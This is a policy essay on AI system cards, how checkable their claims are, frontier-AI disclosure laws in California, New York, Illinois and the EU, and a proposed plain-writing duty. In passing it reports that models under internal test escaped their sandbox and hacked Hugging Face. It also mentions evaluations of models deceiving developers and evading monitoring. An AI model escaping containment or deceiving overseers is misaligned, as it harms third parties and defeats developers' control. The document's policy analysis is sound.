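# Mandatory clear documentation for AI systems: system cards and the limits of checkable claims

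## What system cards are and what they claim

A system card is a document in which an AI developer describes what one of its systems can do, how the developer tested it, what safeguards are in place and what risks remain. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publish one with each major release. Google uses the older name "model card", and Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" serve much the same purpose.

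Developers first published system cards voluntarily. California's SB 53 now requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to publish a transparency report whenever they deploy a new one, and a system card can serve as that report. New York, Illinois and the European Union also have documentation rules. One proposal would go further by adding named officials, deadlines, checklists and public reports, as plain-language laws do. Whether that would help depends a good deal on what system cards contain and how much of it people outside the company could test.

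### From one page to three hundred

The form of the system card comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a proposal by a group mostly at Google. The group had noticed that people usually learned of a machine learning model's flaws only after it had failed someone. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed that such systems erred disproportionately on darker-skinned women. Models' documentation, if they had any, gave buyers little help in spotting such problems.

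Mitchell and colleagues proposed a record of one to two pages with nine headings: model details, intended use, factors that might change performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Developers would report results separately for different groups of people, and for combinations such as age and race, instead of giving a single accuracy figure. The two worked examples, a smile detector and a filter for toxic comments, each did one task that a page or two could cover.

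In 2022 Meta argued for documenting the entire system, because a product usually combines several models with ordinary software, and a card for each model leaves out what the product does as a whole. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to an engine, which goes nowhere without a chassis and wheels. OpenAI gave a related reason in a comment to the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, which published it in *AI System Disclosures* (2024). OpenAI said that a system's effects depend on usage rules, access controls and monitoring as well as on the model.

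The documents then grew much longer. Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, counted one page each for OpenAI's cards on GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), and 60 for GPT-4 (2023). OpenAI's later cards have varied in length, with 52 pages for o1 in 2024, 60 or 64 for GPT-5 in 2025 (Khuu and colleagues give both figures), and 5 for the GPT-5.1 update later that year. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5, in June 2024, had six pages of assessment, according to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), a software tester's exercise for colleagues. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, had more than 200 pages. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, put the June 2026 card for those two models at 319 pages.

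Most of the added pages describe how models behave under test. Developers now disclose, if anything, less about how they build the models. NTIA pointed out that Meta listed the training data of its first LLaMA model by source, with 67% from one web collection, but described the data for LLaMA 2 only as a new mix from publicly available sources. OpenAI declined to give GPT-4's size or training method. Mitchell and colleagues had foreseen some of this and accepted that developers might keep training data and proprietary techniques private.

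### Who writes them and who reads them

A system card is closer to a company's annual report than to an inspector's report, because the developer writes the card and runs most of the tests. For its September 2026 release, Anthropic ran most evaluations in-house and brought in outside testers for some, including METR, a nonprofit that assesses what AI models can do.

Mitchell and colleagues imagined many kinds of readers: engineers choosing between models, businesses deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and people harmed by a model's decisions who might use the card to seek a remedy. The groups that wrote to NTIA disagreed about which readers mattered most. The Association for Computing Machinery had experts and trained community members in mind, Mozilla thought cards could give regulators a starting point for investigations, and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted something for the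 average person. Researchers at Berkeley told the agency that long cards were very important but did not serve users or the people a system affects.

Experts struggle with the length too. The LessWrong reviewer, who reads these documents routinely, admitted to skipping parts of the 319 pages. OpenAI has tried to address this by publishing a short summary alongside the full document. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reduces the launch to seven numbered points. Any careful reader could follow parts of it, such as the sentence explaining that the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Other points rely on phrases like "steganographic CoT reasoning" and "Pareto improvement", and the overview doesn't explain the second.

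### Inside one card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is a representative example of a long system card, though Anthropic has since released version 5.2. The two are one model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and blocks certain requests in biology and computer security, while Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for users Anthropic has vetted. After a four-page summary and a table of contents, the card is organized as follows.

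| Part | Pages | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 11–13 | Training data, paid workers, usage rules, outside testers |
| Catastrophic-risk evaluations | 14–44 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, a model acting against its developer |
| Cyber | 45–58 | Hacking ability and the strength of the safeguards against it |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 59–76 | Harmful requests, child safety, self-harm, political bias, elections |
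| Agentic safety | 77–89 | Misuse when the model operates a computer; malicious instructions hidden in what it reads |
| Alignment assessment | 90–138 | Deception, overstepping of instructions, ability to evade monitoring |
| Model welfare | 139–165 | The model's stated preferences and signs of distress |
| Capabilities | 166–205 | Scores in coding, science, office work, health and many languages |
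| Appendix | from 206 | Interview questions and a list of blocked websites |

Little of the 2018 template survives in this card. It covers training data in less than a page, describing it mainly as "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Results by demographic group, which were central to the template, are limited to a few pages on bias. The card also relies on other documents. The part on catastrophic risk applies rules from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a document of the type that SB 53 calls a frontier AI framework, and updates a separate Risk Report from August. That report contains some of the measurements behind the conclusion that AI is not yet doubling the pace of Anthropic's own research, but Anthropic removed many of them from the public version as sensitive.

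### Six kinds of statement

The simplest facts in the card are administrative. The model's knowledge cutoff, the point where its training data end, is June 2026, and its legal provider in the European Economic Area is Anthropic Ireland.

Test scores fill far more space, and reading them requires knowing a few terms. An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In one evaluation for this card, teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease with the model's help. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of questions and a score. A baseline is a comparison score that helps readers judge whether a result is high or low. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, compared with a baseline of 0.221, the average for human experts.

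A score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and extra training that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. A refusal to answer a question about viruses can look like a lack of knowledge, so Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. On an RNA design task, the model's results improved on every measure when testers gave it 24 hours of computer work instead of the ordinary two, along with eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. A reader therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether the model was weak or poorly tested.

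Comparisons with earlier models are less reliable than they look. On the virology benchmark, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59. But Anthropic had just updated the software that runs the test, and under the old software the order was reversed, with 0.59 for Opus 5 and 0.56 for Mythos 5. Anthropic published both sets of scores and told readers not to read anything into the differences, which seems right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that scores in previous cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because the questions, graders and policies keep changing.

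System cards also state whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, and it has determined that the model "does not cross the CB-2 threshold". OpenAI uses levels called High and Critical. In November it placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High for AI self-improvement and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, according to a company statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

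Whether a model has reached a capability threshold is a judgment that test scores alone don't settle. On the RNA design task, the model's average score beat at least three quarters of 57 human specialists, and one of its runs beat the best of them at predicting how sequences would perform. Anthropic still decided that the model had not reached the CB-2 threshold, because experts who had deliberately tried to get dangerous help from it reported that it rarely had new ideas, reassured users despite real obstacles, and presented guesses as figures. That decision may well be correct, but it depends on how the company's own staff weighed the evidence.

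Judgements about remaining risk cover the safeguards as well as the model. The most important one in the September card is that the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, is now "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity testing.

The last kind of claim is a promise. Anthropic intends to drop one of its biology tests from future cards, and it promises to fix the gap between the helpful-only version its experts tested and the version customers get. Nobody can check a promise when the card is published, but the next card will often show whether the company kept it.

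### What a rule can ask

A legislator who wants better system cards can ask for four separate things: that developers publish the cards on time, include certain listed items, write clearly enough for the cards' readers to understand, and make only true claims.

Enforcing a deadline for system cards only requires checking dates, but the deadline has to specify which version counts, because cards change after release. OpenAI released the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026 and revised it on September 9, 22 and 29. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9 and had corrections by June 11, including to figures labeled with the wrong model's name.

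Checking for listed items is nearly as easy, since an official can compare the table of contents with the list. But an item can be included and still contain almost no information. For example, "a proprietary mix" might satisfy a requirement to describe the training data.

Understanding is harder to judge because it depends on the reader. The US Plain Writing Act, the model for some current proposals, defines plain writing as clear, concise, well organised and suited to its intended audience. But the parties who wrote to NTIA disagreed about who the audience is.

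Truth is independent of the other three. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on the day it released the model, with a summary at the front. But some of the card's scores on HealthBench, a test of how models answer health questions, were wrong because someone had misconfigured the evaluation. No one could have found the error by reading the card, however well it was written. OpenAI found it and corrected the figures 19 days later, with a note in the change log.

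A claim is checkable if an outsider with a stated level of access could say what evidence would show it to be false, and could obtain that evidence. Whether a claim is checkable therefore depends on the access an outsider has. For example, someone who has the virology questions and the version of the model that Anthropic tested can rerun the benchmark and see whether the score is 0.58. An ordinary subscriber has neither, and the safeguards on Fable 5.1 would block part of the attempt.

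Readers also need to know what would count against the claim. A developer can tell them by stating a falsification condition before testing, meaning a result that would show the conclusion to be wrong. Thresholds like CB-2 do this poorly. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the following card, Mowshowitz agreed that the newer model had not reached CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed the verdict. Khuu and colleagues also found requirements too vague to measure when they went through the GPT-5 card claim by claim.

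The biology test that Anthropic plans to drop is much easier to check. It measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would assemble into dangerous viruses and also get past DNA suppliers' screening. A model reaches Anthropic's lower level of concern if it meets all five grading criteria for all ten target viruses by at least one method. Mythos 5.1 did so for one virus. An outsider with the test and the model could check that result in an afternoon. Anthropic is dropping the test because it doubts that the scores reveal much about whether the designs would work in a laboratory, so it no longer trusts its most easily checked claim as a measure of danger.

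## What the law requires AI developers to publish

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, but as of early December 2026 only California's is in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and both legislatures copied most of California's wording. The European Union's AI Act covers far more kinds of AI, but most of the model documents it requires go to officials and business customers.

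### Who California's law covers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun training a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which further train a model after its first training run, so a model can pass the threshold after that run ends.

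Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report, tell the state about critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Large ones must also publish a frontier AI framework and summarize their risk assessments.

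Outsiders can often look up a company's revenue but usually can't find out how much computing went into a model. The Legislature seems to have recognized this problem. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. Its instructions include aiming for definitions that outsiders can verify.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve one of three things:

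- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53, damage doesn't include losses to shareholders or harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. The law therefore doesn't require most of what Anthropic's September card contains on political bias, child safety, model welfare and coding ability.

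A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Sharing it with someone mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally for months without publishing a report on it. However, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

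### A framework the developer writes for itself

A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and judging whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards in response to those judgments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
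5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft and tampering;
8. identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them;
9. governing itself internally so that staff carry out all of the above;
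10. managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The law leaves the substance of all ten subjects to the company. It doesn't set a threshold, name a standard or require outside testing. A developer that wrote "we do not use third parties" would arguably have described its approach to the fifth subject. The sixth lets each company write its own test for when a model has changed enough to need a new report, which gives the company some control over when it must publish.

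SB 53 also requires the developer to comply with its framework, so a company that breaks a rule it has published for itself violates state law. This unusual approach gives companies an incentive to make vague commitments. A company can be penalized for skipping a specific test it promised to run before every release, but it faces little risk if it promised only "appropriate testing." SB 53 does nothing to offset that incentive.

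Companies must review their framework at least once a year and can change it. Within 30 days of a material change, they must publish the new version with a justification. The law doesn't say what makes a justification adequate, and no official has to approve it.

### What goes in the transparency report

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish seven basic facts when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. These are the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

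The list is much shorter than the nine-heading template that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018. It includes intended use but omits metrics, evaluation data, training data and results for different groups of people. A separate California law requires developers to post documentation about training data.

Large developers must add four summaries:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk they carried out under their framework;
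- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
- any other steps they took to follow the framework for this model.

These four summaries are the part of the law that bears most directly on whether a model is dangerous, but the law requires little detail in them. It doesn't define "summary", and a developer doesn't have to give scores, baselines or elicitation methods, or explain what result would have changed its conclusion. The developer must report how far outside evaluators took part, but it can report that none did.

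In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature said the state needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law makes reporting mandatory, but not standardized or objective. It has no standard form or common set of tests, and it only encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice.

SB 53 lets developers include the required information in a larger document, and it gives system cards and model cards as examples. This sensibly spares companies from writing a second document. But the law doesn't require the eleven items to be together or labeled, so a reader who wants to know whether a 200-page card complies has to search for them.

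The law requires developers to "clearly and conspicuously publish" the report on their websites. The adverbs describe how the report must be published, not how it must be written. A company that hid its report behind several menus could therefore be in breach, but one that put an incomprehensible report on its home page probably wouldn't be. The law doesn't define the phrase, and a court could read more into it, but no provision specifies who the report's readers are or requires that they be able to understand it.

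SB 53 requires plain wording only in reports of critical safety incidents, which must include "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Those reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests.

### False statements, redactions and penalties

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they have carried out or complied with their framework. Neither ban is limited to system cards, so a statement in a blog post or an interview could also break the law.

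Both bans exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A statement must meet both conditions, so the exemption does not cover an honest but careless error or a plausible statement that the company knew to be false.

Many errors fall outside the bans. The HealthBench scores that OpenAI got wrong in its GPT-6 Astra card concerned answers to health questions, which have little to do with catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5.1 hadn't reached the company's CB-2 threshold for biological weapons does concern catastrophic risk. But to penalize Anthropic, the state would have to show that the statement was materially false or misleading, which would be hard because Anthropic wrote the threshold and its own staff weighed the evidence. Even then, the company could argue that its judgment was honest and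 reasonable. The bans are better suited to claims about events, such as a company's claim that it ran certain tests.

Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Officials don't check redactions in advance. The Attorney General could presumably seek the unredacted version in a lawsuit, but the law doesn't provide for routine inspection.

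Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A large developer can be liable for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident or not following its own framework. The maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers.

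The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that trained a frontier model and published nothing would be breaking the law but would not face a penalty under that clause.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. They replaced the original article with one close to California's SB 53.

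Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). All three states use the same computing and revenue thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk, ten framework subjects, seven basic items, four risk summaries, system-card rule and good-faith exception. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard because developers sell the same models nationwide.

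The differences lie mainly in administration:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| State body | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
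| Ownership and contact statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three states also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's act requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject (New York State Senate, 2026). California's law doesn't include the words "in detail", and they may give New York's officials a better basis for rejecting a vague framework, though the act doesn't define how much detail is enough. The more important difference is that New York's new office can write rules. It may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency,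 so it might be able to introduce a standard form, or perhaps a rule on clear writing, without new legislation. California's emergency office has no comparable power over transparency reports.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state. It lists the company's names, offices and major owners, along with three people whom officials can contact. These contacts are the closest equivalent in the three laws to the officials named under plain-language laws, but the main contact, who must handle government inquiries, has no duty to make the company's documents clear. The public list of developers that have filed omits the contacts' details.

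The Illinois law adds two requirements. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, and publish the auditor's report with redactions. The four risk summaries must also be in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This is the only provision in the three state laws that links a document's form to checking its content. It could help researchers compare results across companies if developers supply actual scores. But the law doesn't specify a format or any data fields, and making a vague claim machine-readable doesn't make it verifiable.

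In Illinois, the framework duty begins in 2028, but the act sets no delayed date for the transparency report, so that duty appears to begin with the rest of the act in January 2027. For a year, Illinois would then require summaries of assessments made under a framework that it doesn't yet require. This should matter little in practice, because California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

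### The European Union

The AI Act applies more widely than California's law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so needs stricter oversight, once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that this is a tenth of California's threshold. Many of the Act's documentation duties also cover general-purpose models below 10^25 operations.

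The Act requires different documents for different readers. Companies that place models on the market, which the Act calls providers, must prepare technical documentation, including the model's design, training methods, data, computing use, energy consumption and evaluation results. They must give this on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for supervising these models, and to national authorities. They must also provide documentation to companies that build products on the model, and publish a summary of the content used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

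The second set must give the companies that receive it a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, a standard that the American laws lack. The Act can set that standard because it specifies who the readers are and that they need the information to build products and meet their own legal duties. It sets no similar standard for explaining a model's risks to the public.

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help providers comply. Its Model Documentation Form puts the technical information in one place and marks which items are for the AI Office, for national authorities and for companies building on the model. The Code encourages signatories to consider whether they can release any of this information to the public.

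For models with systemic risk, the Code adds a Safety and Security Model Report, which providers send to the AI Office around the time they put the model on the market. It covers much of what a long system card does, including the model's behavior, evaluations, safeguards and outside evaluators' reports. The provider must also justify its decision to proceed and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to a falsification condition, and SB 53 has no similar requirement. The public may never see the report, because signatories publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can also remove sensitive material from the summary.

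These duties started on August 2, 2025, for new models, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2, 2027, to comply. Under the Act, the Commission can fine providers from August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can impose them for incorrect or misleading answers to its requests for information. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, a power that SB 53 does not give California's Attorney General.

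### Pressure to change the rules in 2026

A security incident exposed a gap in SB 53 within its first year. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these incidents triggered California's disclosure rules, and that OpenAI itself revealed the hack.

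Under the law, an incident is critical if someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model, and the result is death or bodily injury. An incident is also critical if a catastrophic risk leads to harm, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in tests designed to draw it out doesn't count. A model can break into another company's computers without meeting any of these definitions. Internal testing doesn't require a transparency report either, because it isn't deployment.

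On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had once opposed. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company called the law an "important foundation". The changes would extend the law to an earlier stage of a model's development, but as reported they would add nothing to the contents of a system card.

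Newsom then signed two bills on auditing on September 9, neither of which changes what developers must publish. SB 813 creates a voluntary state credential for "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems. AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from carrying out audits for compliance with state law. Neither bill requires a developer to commission an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). A developer that does commission one may benefit in court, because SB 813 makes the audit relevant, though not conclusive, if someone sues over harm from a model.

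OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create separate California rules while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the bills Newsom signed on September 30, including measures on automated firing decisions, workplace surveillance, doctors' use of AI, watermarks and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. It doesn't mention any change to frontier developers' reports.

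California may make larger changes. On November 18, Governor Newsom released recommendations from a state agency that had consulted four outside experts. They call for baseline state standards, mandatory independent testing and verification throughout a model's development, and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Developers would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours and disclose how much computing they devote to automating AI development (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

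State standards would change SB 53 substantially, because companies now choose the standards in their own frameworks. These changes are still proposals, and legislators can introduce bills starting December 7.

The federal conflict has been over whether states should have such laws at all. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). In September 2026, leaders of the top AI companies met Trump in Washington and endorsed an approach that favors self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

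OpenAI took a somewhat different public position that month. When it backed the California auditing bills, it also urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, Xinhua reported. A capability-based law would presumably apply to models based on what they can do, whereas the state laws start from how much computing went into them. It would cover dangerous models trained with little computing, but coverage would depend on the same contested evaluations that system cards report.

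The states have prepared for a federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and all three states let developers satisfy incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved. Illinois would let a federal standard substitute for its whole act, but only if it also requires independent audits.

The table below sets each law against the four things that a rule can require of a system card.

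| Law | Published on time | Contains the listed items | Readers can understand it | What it says is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Report due by the day of deployment | Seven basic items; large developers add four risk summaries and a framework on ten subjects | No standard; the law covers only where the report appears | Ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a good-faith exception |
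| New York, RAISE Act | Same, from January 2027 | Same, with the framework "in detail"; a state office may add requirements | No standard so far | Same ban and exception |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same, apparently from January 2027; framework from 2028 | Same, with machine-readable risk summaries | No standard | Same ban and exception; annual independent audit of compliance from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Due when a new model reaches the market, though officials see much of it only on request | Detailed technical documentation, mostly not public; public summary of training content | Companies building on the model must get a good understanding of it; no equivalent for the public on risk | Fines for misleading information supplied to the Commission, which can also test the model |

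## The case for a clear-writing duty modelled on the Plain Writing Act

None of the three state laws sets a standard for whether readers can understand the documents it requires. Federal agencies have had to meet one since 2011, under the Plain Writing Act. Putting AI developers under a similar duty could improve system cards.

### What the Act requires

Congress made clear writing a legal duty for federal agencies with the *Plain Writing Act of 2010*, which President Obama signed on October 13 of that year. Earlier presidents had tried to make agencies write clearly. In its 2010 report on the bill, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform listed Jimmy Carter's 1979 order on simpler forms and Bill Clinton's 1998 memorandum on plain language, and concluded that the effort had since waned.

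The Act covers three kinds of document: those that people need to get a federal benefit or service or to file taxes, those that give information about a benefit or service, and those that explain how to comply with a federal requirement. Tax forms and letters about Social Security are typical examples. The Act exempts regulations. The original bill covered almost everything an agency issued to the public, but the committee narrowed it so that agencies would focus on the documents Americans were most likely to encounter.

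The Act defines plain writing as clear, concise and well-organized text suited to its subject and audience. The definition the House first passed was stronger, requiring writing that "the intended audience can readily understand and use", but the Senate removed those words. The change matters to anyone copying the Act, although William Lacy Clay, who managed the bill in the House, called the Senate's changes "very minor" (Congressional Record, 2010). Under the final wording, an agency could point to headings and short sentences to defend a document that confuses its readers and would have failed the House's test.

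The Act then sets a series of deadlines, all counted from the day it became law:

- Within six months, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, had to issue guidance.
- Within nine months, each agency had to name at least one senior official to oversee the work, train its staff, set up a process for checking its own compliance, and create a plain-writing page that people could reach from its home page. It also had to name a contact for public comments and publish a compliance plan.
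- Within a year, each agency had to use plain writing in every covered document that it issued or substantially revised.
- Within 18 months, and every year after that, each agency had to publish a report on its compliance.

The Act bars courts from reviewing whether an agency has complied, and it gives nobody a right to enforce it, so someone who misses a benefit because they couldn't understand a letter can't sue under it. An agency that ignores the Act risks criticism from the White House, Congress and the public, but no penalty.

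### The guidance behind it

In April 2011, Cass Sunstein, who ran the OMB office that reviews regulations, issued *Final Guidance on Implementing the Plain Writing Act of 2010*, usually called M-11-15. The memo converted the Act's time limits into calendar dates, from July 13, 2011, for naming officials to April 13, 2012, for the first annual report, and filled in several details that the Act had left open.

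Sunstein wanted the senior officials to have agency-wide responsibilities and a role in communications, because the White House would call on them to explain their progress. Each agency's web page had to let the public nominate specific unclear documents for revision. The memo also covered technical documents, the closest thing in government to a system card. An agency preparing a technical document should consider how much its intended readers know about the subject, so a report for engineers can use engineering terms.

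For writing advice, M-11-15 referred agencies to the *Federal Plain Language Guidelines* (2011), written by a network of federal employees. The Guidelines start with the audience, then cover organization, headings, short sections, active verbs, and putting the main idea before its exceptions. The last part covers paraphrase tests (readers explain a passage in their own words), usability tests (readers try to use the document), and controlled comparisons of two versions.

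The Guidelines are no longer at the address in Sunstein's memo. In 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs many government websites, redirected the site that hosted them. The Center for Plain Language, a nonprofit, has reposted them. A newer federal guide, *Principles of plain language*, keeps much of the advice, including a recommendation to summarize long documents at the start. It also explains that plain language does not mean writing for eighth graders unless they are the intended readers. A law on system cards that relied on outside guidelines would need to require that a copy be kept.

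The National Archives' *2025 Plain Writing Report* (2026) is one of the annual reports produced under the Act. It names the agency's Chief of Management and Administration as the senior official for plain writing. It also reports that editors handled 179 requests that year, including 1,936 pages of text, and that 27 employees completed an online course. It contains no measure of whether readers understood the documents any better.

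### Why copy it for system cards

The best argument for copying the Act is that officials could enforce a clear-writing duty without first agreeing on how to measure risk. Specialists may dispute what result would show that a model had reached CB-2, Anthropic's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. An official would only need to check whether a reader could tell what Anthropic had concluded, how sure it was and where to find the evidence. People who think developers exaggerate the dangers and people who think they play them down could both support such a duty.

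A clear-writing duty would also help people who want to test the claims in system cards. A vague sentence is hard to refute because nobody can be sure what it claims, and an editor who tries to make it plain will often find that no number supports it.

The duty would also be cheap. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2010 that training and reporting under the House bill would cost about $5 million a year across the federal government, and expected no significant increase in the cost of preparing documents. In 2022 it gave a similar estimate for the *Clear and Concise Content Act*, a bill to widen the Plain Writing Act. Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, could easily afford an editor and some reader testing.

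Naming an official responsible for clear writing makes it harder for everyone to assume it is someone else's job. Jason Chaffetz, a Utah Republican who led the opposition to the Plain Writing Act in its final House debate, thought $5 million was too much to spend on telling agencies to do what they should already be doing. He preferred that the head of an agency that couldn't write plainly "fire somebody". But the agency head would have to decide who was responsible before firing the right person.

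Plain-language laws already apply to companies. Michael Blasie, a law professor who catalogs them, has counted at least 998 in the United States, according to WordRake's *A Primer on Plain Language Laws*. Some cover leases, loans, insurance policies and medical consent forms.

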